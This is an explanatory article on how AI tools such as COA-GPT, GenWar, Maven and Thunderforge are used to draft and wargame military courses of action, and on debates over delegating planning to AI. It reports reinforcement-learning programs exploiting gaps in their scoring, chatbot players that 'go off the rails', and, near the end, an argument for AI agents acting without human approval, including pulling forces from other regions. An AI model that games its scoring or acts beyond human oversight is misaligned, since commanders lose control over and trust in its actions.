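# AI in military planning and wargaming: courses of action, deception and human command

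## How a military staff plans, and where AI is now used

Military planning turns a mission from a higher headquarters into an order that subordinate units can carry out. The commander has the authority to decide, while a staff of officers does most of the analysis. They study the enemy and the ground, draft candidate plans, test them in a wargame (a structured contest in which players make opposing decisions and work out the consequences) and write the order. Software has helped with parts of this for decades. Armed forces are now adding large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which can produce text for nearly every stage of planning. How much the models help, and how much harm a wrong answer does, varies considerably between stages.

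### From mission to candidate plans

The US Army plans using the military decision-making process (MDMP). Its field manual *FM 6-0* (2014, amended 2016) describes the process at length in a chapter that *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced. The seven steps remain: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval, and production of the order. A COA is one candidate plan for accomplishing the mission, setting out who does what, where, when and why.

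Suppose a division orders one of its brigades, about 4,000 soldiers, to seize a bridge site on a river within 48 hours so that a second brigade can cross behind it.

On receipt of the mission, the brigade staff collects maps, the division's order and its own current estimates, and the commander divides up the time. Under the customary one-third, two-thirds rule, a headquarters keeps at most a third of the available time for its own planning and leaves the rest to its subordinates. With 48 hours available, the brigade gets 16 and its battalions get 32. A battalion that applies the same rule keeps about 11 hours and passes 21 to its companies. Very little time may remain at the bottom of the chain. Perez (2025), in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, describes junior leaders who must plan in one or two hours after a change of orders, when their training courses gave them four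 to eight. This shortage of time is a large part of the appeal of faster planning tools. The brigade can pass the hours that software saves down the chain, though its staff may also spend them on its own plan.

Mission analysis comes next. Army doctrine ranks it as the most important step, because no later planning can make up for misunderstanding the problem. The intelligence section studies the enemy, terrain, weather and civilians around the river, and models the enemy's possible COAs, including at least the most likely and the most dangerous. Here it might judge that the defenders will probably stay in place on the far bank, and that their most dangerous COA is an armoured counterattack when half of the brigade is across. The operations section identifies the brigade's tasks from the division's order. The order states some tasks, such as seizing the crossing site, and the staff has to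 infer others, such as bringing bridging equipment forward. The operations section also runs the plan for collecting missing information.

Planning has to go on while much of that information is still missing, so the staff makes assumptions. "The bridge can bear a tank" is an assumption until an engineer has inspected the bridge, and staffs are supposed to keep replacing assumptions with facts. The manual defines "fact" more loosely than everyday usage does, and includes statements that people only think are true at the time. A false report listed as a fact at this stage will affect all the planning that follows.

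The commander then issues the commander's intent, a statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, typically three to five sentences long. Leaders two levels down should be able to remember it and act on it when the plan no longer fits events. The commander also tells the staff which COAs to explore and which to ignore. Finally, the commander approves the criteria for comparing COAs before anyone has drafted one, which makes it harder to tilt the criteria towards a favourite.

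COA development starts with rough arithmetic. The Army's historical planning ratios are three attackers to each defender in a prepared position, and two and a half to each defender in a hasty one. If three enemy companies hold prepared positions at the bridge, the brigade needs nine companies to attack them. If it has only nine, a frontal assault leaves no reserve. Downstream, where two enemy companies hold hasty positions, an attack would need only five, leaving four for other tasks.

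Planners must not choose a COA on such numbers alone. According to the manual, defenders have historically had a better than even chance against an attacker about three times their strength, so meeting the ratio does not guarantee success. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) gives evidence on both sides of the long debate over military metrics. An analysis of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991 found that force ratios helped explain outcomes. In Vietnam, however, American commanders tracked progress by counting enemy dead, and units inflated the count to please their superiors. Computer analysis based on such counts would have the same problem.

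Each COA takes the form of a written statement and a sketch map, which together give every subordinate unit its task and purpose. The COA also identifies the main effort, the reserve, the phases of the operation and the places where the commander will accept risk. It then has to pass five tests:

- Feasible: the brigade can do it with the time, space and resources it has. A COA that needs two bridging companies fails if the division can lend only one.
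- Acceptable: the gain justifies the cost and risk. An assault might take the bridge and still fail this test, if the losses would leave the brigade too weak to hold it.
- Suitable: it accomplishes the mission within the commander's intent and guidance. Blowing up the bridge would keep the enemy's reserve away, but the division wants to cross.
- Distinguishable: it differs significantly from the other COAs, for instance in manoeuvre, phasing or use of the reserve. The same attack an hour later is not a second COA.
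- Complete: it covers the whole job, including the supporting operations and supply. A COA that ends when the first soldiers reach the far bank is unfinished.

The US Marine Corps uses the same five criteria. In the Marine Corps University's *COA War Game*, a training course, a COA must meet these and then a second set that the commander chooses, such as speed or a limit on casualties. The Army manual also warns staffs against the common trick of presenting one good COA among several throwaways. The commander hears a briefing on the COAs and may accept, alter or combine them, or reject them all and have the staff start again.

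### Wargaming, comparison and the order

The fourth step is COA analysis, in which the staff wargames each surviving COA. Each turn consists of an action, a reaction and a counteraction. In the river example, an infantry battalion crosses in boats (action), the enemy sends its armoured reserve against the bridgehead (reaction), and the brigade responds with attack helicopters (counteraction). According to the Marine Corps University course, the friendly side moves twice because the purpose is to test and refine the friendly COA, not the enemy's. The turns continue until the players have worked through the critical event.

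The useful output is mostly detail, such as whether the helicopters could be over the river at a given hour. If they need 40 minutes' warning, the commander must decide to launch them when the enemy reserve is still 40 minutes away, and somebody must be watching the road at that distance. The staff has then identified a decision point (a place and time at which the commander must choose) and the information that the choice depends on. They record these details in a synchronisation matrix, a table with times across the top and units down the side. They can play out the whole operation in belts across the map, follow one avenue of approach at a time, or concentrate on a single critical area. The Army manual's examples for the last method, the "box", include a river-crossing site.

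Players should not defend a COA just because they wrote it or guess at what the commander wants to hear, and they should leave comparing COAs until later. These rules exist because the players are, by design, the people most involved in writing the COAs, so they know the plan best but are also judging their own work.

Other events called wargames have different purposes. A wargame for study begins with a sponsor's question, which may be unrelated to any current operation. A guide on opanalytics.ca leaves open at the outset whether a wargame is the right way to answer that question. A training exercise tests headquarters and the people in them. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Joint Warfare Centre Advances AI in NATO Training and Exercises* (2026) concerns exercises of this kind, the largest and most complex that NATO runs at the operational and strategic levels. Software's success in one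 setting is weak evidence that it will work in another, since an AI opponent that keeps a training audience busy may be poor at finding the flaw in a brigade's plan for a river crossing.

In step five, the staff compares the COAs, usually with a decision matrix. The table below is an invented example for the river crossing. On each criterion, the better COA gets 1 and the worse gets 2, so the COA with the lower total wins.

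| Criterion | Weight | Assault at the bridge | Crossing downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected losses | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Size of reserve | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 11 | 10 |

The downstream crossing wins by a point. If speed had a weight of 5, the assault at the bridge would win 13 to 14. A computer can do the sum instantly, but the result depends on the weights, which reflect the commander's judgement of what matters.

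The staff recommends a COA, and in step six the commander approves one, with or without changes. In step seven the staff writes the order. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a staff guide of December 2020, lists the order's contents as the situation, the mission, the commander's intent, the organisation of the force, the concept of operations, tasks for each unit and coordinating instructions. One measure of a good plan in the guide is whether it helps the force act effectively when something unforeseen happens, so a fluent and well-formatted order may still be a bad one.

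Planning continues after the order is issued. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (LSCO means large-scale combat operations) reports that divisions in large exercises keep running the MDMP during the fighting. Staffs often do it badly. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) introduces a handbook meant to reverse the poor performance observers saw at the Army's training centres, and reports that staffs do better when they have practised beforehand. So the realistic alternative to an AI-assisted staff is often a tired and under-practised one.

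### Red cells, red teams and security tests

A red cell plays the enemy in a wargame, and a good one tries to win. In a brigade, the intelligence officer usually does this job, but software can also be used for it.

A red team is made up of people from outside the planning group who challenge its assumptions, evidence and plan. In the U.S. Army manual, the red team gives the commander and the intelligence officer an independent way to explore alternatives, and it considers the views of allies and others as well as the enemy's. For example, it might ask why the planners are sure that a bridge will still be standing, whereas a red cell would normally accept that assumption and defend the bridge.

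Software engineers use "red-teaming" in another sense, to mean trying to make an AI system leak data, break its rules or otherwise misbehave. This tests the security of the tool. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon put ChatGPT through months of this testing before approving it for unclassified work. A pass means that officials accept the risk of running the software, but the testing does not cover the plans that officers later write with it.

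### What AI adds, and who has it

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends options for a person who has the authority to decide. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on handwritten decision trees. Later systems learned patterns from data instead. Some recognise vehicles in images, and others can generate and rank courses of action.

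A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on a large amount of text to produce text, plans or code in answer to a prompt. An AI agent is an LLM set up to work towards a goal in several steps, using tools. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes an agent as a model inside "scaffolding" made up of tools, memory and planning loops. A chatbot might draft one course of action on request, while an agent could look up the enemy's last known positions, draft three courses of action, run each through a simulation and write up the results. Nichols notes that in 2023 models had an even chance of finishing tasks that take a human expert four minutes, and that by August 2026 the figure had passed 16 hours, the most that the evaluation group METR can reliably measure. The tasks are mainly technical, such as programming, and performance across them is uneven.

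In September 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence". In later Pentagon texts the phrase may refer to an ordinary chatbot, and does not mean AI beyond human ability.

The most widespread military AI service is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and 80,000 users, and had 1.5 million by June 2026 (Constantin, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, 2026). Constantin calls these daily users, but Nichols says only "users", which is the safer reading. At the end of August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok and extended access to 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). By late September more than 2 million people had used the platform in a single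 week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026), and about half a million counted as "power users" (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026).

These totals are weak evidence of how much AI is used in operational planning, because they don't separate a planner comparing COAs from a clerk tidying an email. The use officials boasted of in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) was paperwork. Secrecy also limits the use of AI in planning. The military version of ChatGPT may handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, according to *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026). Plans for real operations are normally classified, so planners may not use it for them.

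The Maven Smart System, from the US company Palantir, is much closer to operations. It combines data from many command systems and lets staffs run AI tools on it. By April 2025 the US combatant commands, the major regional and functional headquarters, were already using it heavily to share and analyse planning data, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). US forces have since used it in the war on Iran. NATO's operational headquarters also adopted it in April 2025. In March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley told Janes that NATO was installing it in all of its operational headquarters.

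NATO's version of Maven reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. Some accounts place this in August, probably because the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) is dated 12 August. The milestone means that the software met the headquarters' requirements, but it doesn't show how good anyone's plans are. The system is cleared to run on NATO's classified network and can work with models from several companies, including France's Mistral and the American firm Meta. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that it gained more than 50 applications during 2025. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, Maven automated some of the scripting and some of the opposing force's responses, which is red-cell work.

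Less is publicly known about tools built specifically to write courses of action (COAs). Gallitelli describes COA-GPT, which generates COAs with an LLM, as experimental. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to bring AI agents into campaign planning, began as a prototype.

There is less public evidence about countries outside the United States and NATO. Gallitelli describes Russia and Ukraine as racing to speed up targeting and battlefield analysis with AI. Wood and colleagues cite Clearview AI's offer of its facial-recognition service to Ukraine, but identifying faces is intelligence work and very different from drafting a brigade's order. On China, Gallitelli writes of billions of dollars going into civilian and military AI. Spending on that scale makes work on planning tools likely, but it does not show that Chinese staffs use them. The public evidence on China's planning systems allows little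 more than educated guesses. Wood and colleagues caution that outsiders often have to rely on such guesses because much of the design of military systems is secret or only partly public.

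## How AI systems generate and compare courses of action

A planning tool has to propose courses of action (COAs) and check whether they are any good. Designers divide these tasks in different ways among language models, simulators, written rules and people, and one arrangement can catch a mistake that another misses. COA-GPT is the easiest system to examine because its developers published the full instructions they gave the model.

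### COA-GPT, from mission to plan

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe a planning assistant that they built for the US Army around OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They did not retrain the model. They put everything it needed to know about the operation into the prompt, a method called in-context learning, so the same system can take a new map or a new set of units at once. The prompt combines four kinds of input:

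- Mission: cross a river from west to east by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective called Lion.
- Terrain: a few sentences about the river, with the name and exit coordinates of each of its four bridges.
- Units: a list in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with the number, type, side and position of every unit. The list includes the enemy's units.
- Doctrine: five sentences that name the forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and the main offensive and defensive tasks. They hardly explain any of these, so GPT-4 had to supply the meaning from its general training.

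A second version used a GPT-4 model that can read images, and also received a satellite picture with the units drawn on it.

From this the model writes a COA with a name, a short account of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit. There are two commands to choose from. A unit can move to a point and fight whatever it meets on the way, or it can attack one particular enemy unit. (The template in the prompt also shows a plain "move" command that is missing from the list of permitted ones, a reminder that errors can enter with the instructions.)

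The prompt also tells the model to explain why its COA is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the five tests that a human staff applies. This is a weak check because the model can write a fluent defence of a bad plan. The fifth test, completeness, is reduced to checking that every friendly unit has a command, so a COA can pass without any planning for fuel, ammunition or what happens on the far bank.

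Next, the software draws the plan as arrows on a map, and the user asks for changes in ordinary language. In normal use a commander could ask for anything, but for their experiment Goecks and Waytowich fixed two instructions in advance and applied them to every plan. The first told both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The second sent only the scout to hold one of the bridges and split the other ground units into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery. A person supplied these tactical ideas, so any improvement after this step shows that the model can carry out a good idea, not that it can come up with one.

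The last step is a simulation. Every unit follows its single command until the battle ends, and the software counts the points.

### What the score rewards

The simulator was StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game whose units Army researchers had altered to resemble tanks, infantry, artillery and helicopters. In the TigerClaw scenario, 16 friendly units attack 17 enemy units across a river valley. The friendly side gains 10 points each time one of its units crosses a bridge or destroys an enemy unit, and loses 10 each time one retreats over a bridge or is lost.

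The two plans below are invented, and neither involves a retreat.

| | COA A | COA B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge crossings | 14 (+140) | 10 (+100) |
| Enemy units destroyed | 15 (+150) | 13 (+130) |
| Friendly units lost | 6 (−60) | 1 (−10) |
| Score | 230 | 220 |

COA A wins by 10 points but leaves the commander with 10 of 16 units, while COA B leaves 15. A commander who has to fight again the next day would probably prefer B, and B would score higher if losses were penalized slightly more. With a penalty of p points per lost unit, A scores 290 − 6p and B scores 230 − p, so B wins when p is above 12. The ranking therefore depends on a penalty that a researcher chose when setting up the game, whereas in the Army's own process the commander approves the criteria.

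The total also deducts the same number of points for a lost scout as for a lost tank unit. A unit that crosses a bridge, destroys one enemy unit and is then wiped out still earns a net 10 points, so the scoring rewards one-for-one trades on the far bank. The published rule gives no points for taking Lion, although the mission was to seize it.

### How COA-GPT did

Goecks and Waytowich generated five courses of action for each variant of the system and ran each one ten times. Because StarCraft II is mostly deterministic and nearly all of the variation came from differences between the plans, the effective sample size is closer to five per variant than to 50.

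COA-GPT was compared with earlier programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error, and with one human expert who played it 15 times. With only text as input and no human feedback, it scored higher on average than all of the earlier programs. Before feedback, the version that also received a picture only matched them. Feedback raised the average score and narrowed the spread, as expected when every plan gets the same two corrections. The best variant scored 3.4% below the human expert.

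That is a good score for a plan written in seconds, but COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, even after feedback. The expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT lost more because it gave each unit a single command, while the expert and the earlier programs could redirect their units throughout the battle. COA-GPT also destroyed about as many enemy units as the earlier programs, yet it scored higher, so its lead must have come from more bridge crossings or fewer retreats. The scoring rule gives getting units over the river as much weight as keeping them alive.

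The comparison with the expert is also strange, because the expert played the game with a mouse and keyboard and reacted to events, while COA-GPT's plan was fixed at the start. This makes the 3.4% gap more impressive in one way, but it also means that nobody in the experiment wrote a plan in advance for other people to carry out, as a staff does.

The enemy's ground units moved to fixed positions covering the three main crossings and fired on anything that came within range, while its one aviation unit flew a fixed patrol. The model had the coordinates of every enemy unit from the start, and no hidden reserve appeared. In the earlier example of the brigade at the bridge, this would mean having a perfect intelligence map and facing a defender who never launches the armoured counterattack. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about planning against an enemy who hides, bluffs or adapts.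 Goecks and Waytowich listed a more dynamic opponent as future work.

GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The problems with the scoring and the enemy would remain with any model.

COA-GPT has changed a great deal since the 2024 version. In July 2026 it was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experiment, at Fort Irwin in California. Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes it as a testbed in which researchers can swap components, including the AI, without rebuilding the rest. Leaders at several levels of command can now direct AI agents by drawing on a shared map. This addresses a weakness of the earlier version, because a hand-drawn arrow often conveys a commander's meaning better than a paragraph with coordinates.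 The announcement says the system could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but it gives no scores or losses for the plans. The laboratory still calls the platform experimental, and one of its next questions is how such tools change a planning staff's work.

### Plans against an enemy who reacts

Two pieces of research from 2026 show how much a passive enemy can flatter a plan.

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a project at Zhengzhou University in China, splits planning among several AI agents. A Pathfinder proposes routes. An Analyst runs a quick forward simulation of each route to estimate losses, time and the chance of success. A Planner turns the results into timed actions for bombers and their escorting fighters. A Validator, which uses fixed rules rather than a language model, checks the plan against hard limits such as ammunition and timing, and sends a faulty plan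 back to the Planner with a list of errors.

The Validator checks only whether the side's own forces could carry out the plan. To test whether the plan would work, the system runs it in a second simulation against an opponent that predicts where the important aircraft are heading and moves its defences to meet them. The average failure rate of plans was 31.8% higher against this opponent than against a defender that followed set rules.

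The full set of agents succeeded in 61% of runs against the reacting opponent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote its plans without the other agents, succeeded in 49%, as did DeepSeek-V3. Two other models succeeded in 13% and 3%. The choice of model evidently matters a lot, though the figures are somewhat noisy, since Gemini and DeepSeek both did better on the "difficult" setting than on the "easy" one. The simulator also models air strikes in only two dimensions, and the opponent learned to predict movements from data produced by the same simulator. Still, the work shows that Chinese academics are designing such systems.

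Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, isolated the effect of the enemy's choices in a much simpler setting. They generated 50 artificial scenarios, held the friendly plan fixed in each one, and varied only how many responses the enemy generated. The friendly side won 46 scenarios (92%) when the enemy generated a single response, and 41 (82%) when it generated eight and used the best. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many responses the enemy could try.

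Simple random-sampling programs generated the plans in this test, and Vidra and colleagues warn that their scoring may favor plans that no expert would accept. The size of the drop is probably specific to their test, but other tests should show a change in the same direction, since an enemy with more options is unlikely to do worse.

### Learning by trial and error

The earlier programs that COA-GPT outscored came from *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (Waytowich, Hare and colleagues, 2022). These programs used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives points and gradually favours the actions that earn more. They already used the scoring rule of plus and minus 10. Thirty-five copies of the program trained in parallel for about 112,000 simulated battles.

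An untrained program in such a game mostly moves aimlessly and learns little. The researchers therefore recorded a human playing the scenario and started the program near the end of that recording, when a few good moves were enough to complete the task. Once the program had matched the human's score in at least 50 battles, they moved the starting point back by a fifth of the game, and repeated this until it could play from the beginning. They call this a curriculum. They also compared two ways of showing the program the battlefield, as a map image or as a list of numbers. Average losses per battle were as follows:

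| Player | Friendly units lost | Enemy units destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 2.80 | 17.00 |
| Curriculum, map image | 2.94 | 13.17 |
| Curriculum, list of numbers | 10.66 | 13.08 |
| No curriculum, map image | 13.57 | 15.02 |
| No curriculum, list of numbers | 11.22 | 12.33 |

With the map image, the program without a curriculum destroyed more of the enemy than the one with a curriculum, but it lost more than four times as many units. In this case the score properly penalizes those losses. Leaving crossings aside, the program with the curriculum earns about 102 points from kills minus losses, and the one without earns about 15. Goecks and Waytowich used these programs as their baselines two years later. They reported that COA-GPT lost more units than the baselines, some of which were already losing more than ten units per battle, in a scenario where COA-GPT had 16.

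In reinforcement learning, the program repeatedly tries actions and receives a score, in this case 112,000 times. This checking is thorough but narrow, because the program learns whatever raises its score, including ways to exploit gaps in the scoring. It also learns to beat the particular opponent it trained against, which here was the game's built-in player with hand-written rules. The researchers tested the finished program on the same scenario it had trained on. Moving it to another river or giving it different units would probably require more training, which is hard to arrange when a brigade has 16 hours to plan.

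The trained program selects a unit, an action and a rough location hundreds of times in a battle. These selections also aren't a COA in the staff's sense, because they include no statement of purpose or main effort for a commander to approve or a battalion to work from. A language model at least writes text that a staff can read and question.

### Following doctrine step by step

A third approach copies the staff's procedure and uses a different kind of software for each step. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), of South Korea's defence ministry, its defence research agency and Inha University, describe such a design in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. They argue against using a single model to turn raw data into a finished plan, mainly because a commander could not see how it reached its answer.

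In one design, a language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the assigned and implied tasks. Simple rules are enough to mark out the area of operations. Mapping software, much of which already exists, combines layers for rivers, roads, high ground and weather. Other models then estimate where the enemy is and what it may do, generate friendly courses of action (COAs) and play them out in a wargame. The system ranks the COAs by probability of success, expected damage and reliability, and has to show in which phase each one gains or loses its advantage.

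To map enemy forces, the system starts with a template of how the enemy's doctrine arranges them, for example with command posts on high ground along the main axis of attack and artillery behind a hill. It fits the template to the terrain and adds the units that observers have seen. A generative model then estimates the rest. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

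The dashes matter because they mark a position as a guess. Suppose the model places an artillery battery behind a ridge north of the bridge because doctrine would put one there. If a planner copies the map on to a slide and somebody redraws the symbol without its dashes, others may treat the guess as fact and build the rest of the plan on it. Park and colleagues, like US Army doctrine, single out mission analysis as the step to get right, and they warn that poor intelligence work leads to poor predictions about the enemy.

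Their checking stage also has weaknesses. The wargame tests friendly COAs against only the enemy's most likely COA, whereas American staffs are also supposed to consider the most dangerous one. In the river example, this would leave out the armoured counterattack. They also suggest that the model that generates and analyses friendly COAs could do the same for the enemy, provided it has learned the enemy's doctrine. This saves effort, but if the model has a blind spot, such as night river crossings, neither side in the wargame will exploit it. Both the map and the wargame could be wrong if the enemy departs from doctrine.

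All of this is still a design, and the three authors leave validation by simulation to future work. They say that current AI can generate every possible course of action once it has good data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces, but they report no test of that claim. They want human commanders to keep final authority.

### Language models with a physics simulator

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre that works for the US government, uses a different method to keep a language model's output accurate. Its GenWar tools connect the model to the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), an established military simulator that calculates how weapons and vehicles perform.

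AFSIM is powerful but very hard to use. Preparing one scenario often takes a team of specialists a month or more, according to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025), and one APL manager still could not do anything with it after a week of training. In GenWar, the user describes the plan in plain English and a language model translates it into inputs for AFSIM. The model may still make things up, but the simulator rejects inputs that are physically impossible, such as, in APL's example, a plan that lands 16 aircraft on the moon.

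The reported time savings refer to different tasks. Translating a request takes minutes. Results come back in about a minute, according to AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*. Building a new scenario took just under two weeks in early 2025, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025). The quick answers are less detailed than those from traditional studies, which take three months to a year. APL does not expect GenWar to replace those studies.

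In the simplest arrangement, a person proposes a course of action, the model translates it and the simulator checks it. APL is also working on having the AI propose courses of action. In that early work, its researchers replaced the human analyst who writes a concept, runs it and studies the result with a language model. They also built a scenario with two friendly players and one enemy, any of whom could be a person or a model. In the planned version of GenWar Sim, AI players will propose moves and test them alongside the analysts, according to Johns Hopkins APL (2025). Software could try thousands of variations, while a staff can usually wargame about three plans.

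The simulator can't detect a translation error that is physically possible. Suppose an officer asks for the reserve to cross after the helicopters have silenced the enemy's guns, and the model enters both movements for the same hour. Both can happen at once, so AFSIM would run the scenario and return precise results for a plan the officer didn't request. Somebody would have to read the translated scenario to notice the error, but GenWar is meant for people who can't read AFSIM inputs.

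Vidra and colleagues found that one of their settings, which was supposed to change how a scenario was framed, had no effect on the plans because the software stored the setting but ignored it. Their test of how sensitive the plans were to framing therefore gave a result of exactly zero, which a hurried reader could have mistaken for evidence that the plans were robust. The team caught the error because their system kept the settings, plans and scores separately, so they could compare them.

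APL also has a tool that replaces human players with chatbots in political and strategic games. These games have no physical model to constrain the chatbots, and the lab's James Miller admitted that the version without any humans "loves to go off the rails".

### Thunderforge

Thunderforge applies similar ideas at the level of entire theatres of war. In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to lead the project, and its first users were the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* reports that the military asked for software to process large volumes of planning documents, draft plans and orders, wargame COAs automatically and compare their advantages and risks, which together cover most of the planning process.

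The parts come from several companies. Anduril's Lattice system shares data between sources, and language models from Microsoft and Scale AI extract details from reports and write drafts for staff officers to review, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*. Staff officers spend hundreds of hours searching old, incompatible computer systems for facts that a large deployment depends on, such as the loads that bridges can bear and the stocks of spare parts.

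Several agents then review the plan, each from the perspective of a different military domain, and flag weaknesses that the human planners may have missed. According to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, the system is ultimately meant to query internal databases and run the Pentagon's own simulations, including one called SAFE-SiM. The Indo-Pacific Command tried early versions in 2025. At the time of its Pacific Sentry exercise, an official there told Defense One that the command was already using a language model to assess COAs (*INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025). According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, by October 2026 agents were building simulation scenarios in hours instead of the weeks specialists had needed, and mission analysis took 36% less time. The summary promotes an eBook by Scale AI, so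 these are best read as the contractor's figures.

Thunderforge has three possible checks: the other agents, the simulations and the staff. It is unclear how much the agents contribute. If they all run on the same model, they may well share its mistakes, although Scale AI says its agents draw on a range of models. The one relevant experiment here is not encouraging. Vidra and colleagues set up a council of five specialised planners, had enemy agents attack each plan, and revised the two best plans in response. The friendly side won 82% of the time, no more often than with a single unrevised plan, even though the enemy now had only four responses to choose from instead of eight. The council consisted of simple programs, though, and agents built on language models might find more flaws.

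The input data may also be unreliable. An enemy may have planted some of them, and even genuine data are rarely in a usable state. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) points out that in one Air Force trial of a COA tool, the vendor cleaned the data before giving the software the problem. A headquarters at war will seldom have data prepared this way. The paper also describes Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026 to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously. It is meant to offer commanders options within seconds, which leaves no time for anyone to inspect the inputs first.

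Dan Tadross of Scale AI says that Thunderforge should move planners from being "in the loop", where they manage each step, to being "on the loop", where they judge the resulting options. Bryce Goodman, who leads the project for the Defense Innovation Unit, has warned that a language model might produce a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. A simulator with a decent map would reject that route, but it would probably accept a navigable route to the wrong port. A planner who sees only the finished options may also miss that error.

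## Three views of what AI should do in command planning

Tadross's phrase "on the loop" describes one way to divide planning between commanders and software. Other officers, officials and researchers would give software much more of the work, or much less. Supporters of delegation expect war to move too fast for human planners, so they want AI to do most of the planning while the commander supplies the intent. Supporters of the staff-aid view want AI to do staff work that people then check and take responsibility for. Supporters of the proof-first view would keep AI out of high-stakes recommendations until there are adequate tests and rules for it. Few people hold any of these views without qualification, and some of the best-known advocates of speed stop well short of full delegation.

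### Delegation: AI plans and the commander supplies the intent

The official case for Thunderforge is mostly about speed. According to Breaking Defense, the Defense Innovation Unit's Goodman blamed decades-old planning methods and technology for a "fundamental mismatch" between the pace of modern war and the military's ability to respond. ExecutiveGov's *DIU Taps Scale AI for Thunderforge Program to Accelerate DOD-Wide AI Use* quotes the launch statement's promise of planning and adaptation "at machine speed".

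The fullest version of the argument comes from the company that is building Thunderforge and hopes to sell more systems like it. According to Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), a plan for a whole theatre of war can take two years to write, and even small changes can take months. The result is a binder that describes the world as it was when the staff began. Detailed computer modelling, which could show whether the plan still works, is often the first thing that staffs drop in a crisis because it takes too long. The argument runs roughly as follows:

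1. A side that can make and carry out sound decisions sooner than its opponent has an important edge, called decision advantage.
2. Human staffs plan too slowly to gain that edge or keep it.
3. AI agents can do most of the planning much faster without making the decisions worse.
4. China is working on similar systems, so the United States can't count on facing a slow opponent.
5. Therefore agents should make the first attempt at interpreting events and drafting options, while commanders set the intent, judge the options and own the risk.

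Scale AI compares decision advantage to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for every one of the opponent's. The company also concedes that standard measures of AI reliability are still immature. Without mature measures, nobody can show that decisions stay as good when planning speeds up.

The Defense Innovation Unit accepts the premises about speed, but its public statements do not call for removing people from planning. Scale AI said at the launch that its tools would be "always under human oversight", and its later paper says that the commander still decides, although it acknowledges that systems cut off by jamming may have to run on their own for long periods. Admiral Sam Paparo, head of Indo-Pacific Command, has called AI "not a replacement for human decisions", according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*. A commentary in Defense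 One (2025), by someone who ran AI experiments at Marine Corps University, goes a little further and predicts the end of traditional staff roles, but still with a human in the loop.

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, holds the full position. His essay *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) is about war after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people. He expects AGI by 2035 at the latest, and possibly within months. His first premise is that when two AGI-run forces meet, the decisive early battles will move faster than any human can follow. His second is that a side which slows down so a person can approve an action, or even just intervene, will lose its forces during the delay. On this view, even Scale AI's "on the loop" is too slow. Lacey concludes that because the machines will still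 need a purpose, people must set it beforehand in a commander's intent, which will be the last order they give the system.

One of his examples shows how much authority this would delegate. If a swarm of 10,000 drones loses 1,000 against its first target, software commanders can reassign some of the remaining 9,000. If losses in the Taiwan Strait become very heavy, higher-level agents may pull in forces from other regions or abandon operations in the strait, a decision that in most wars would go to a head of government.

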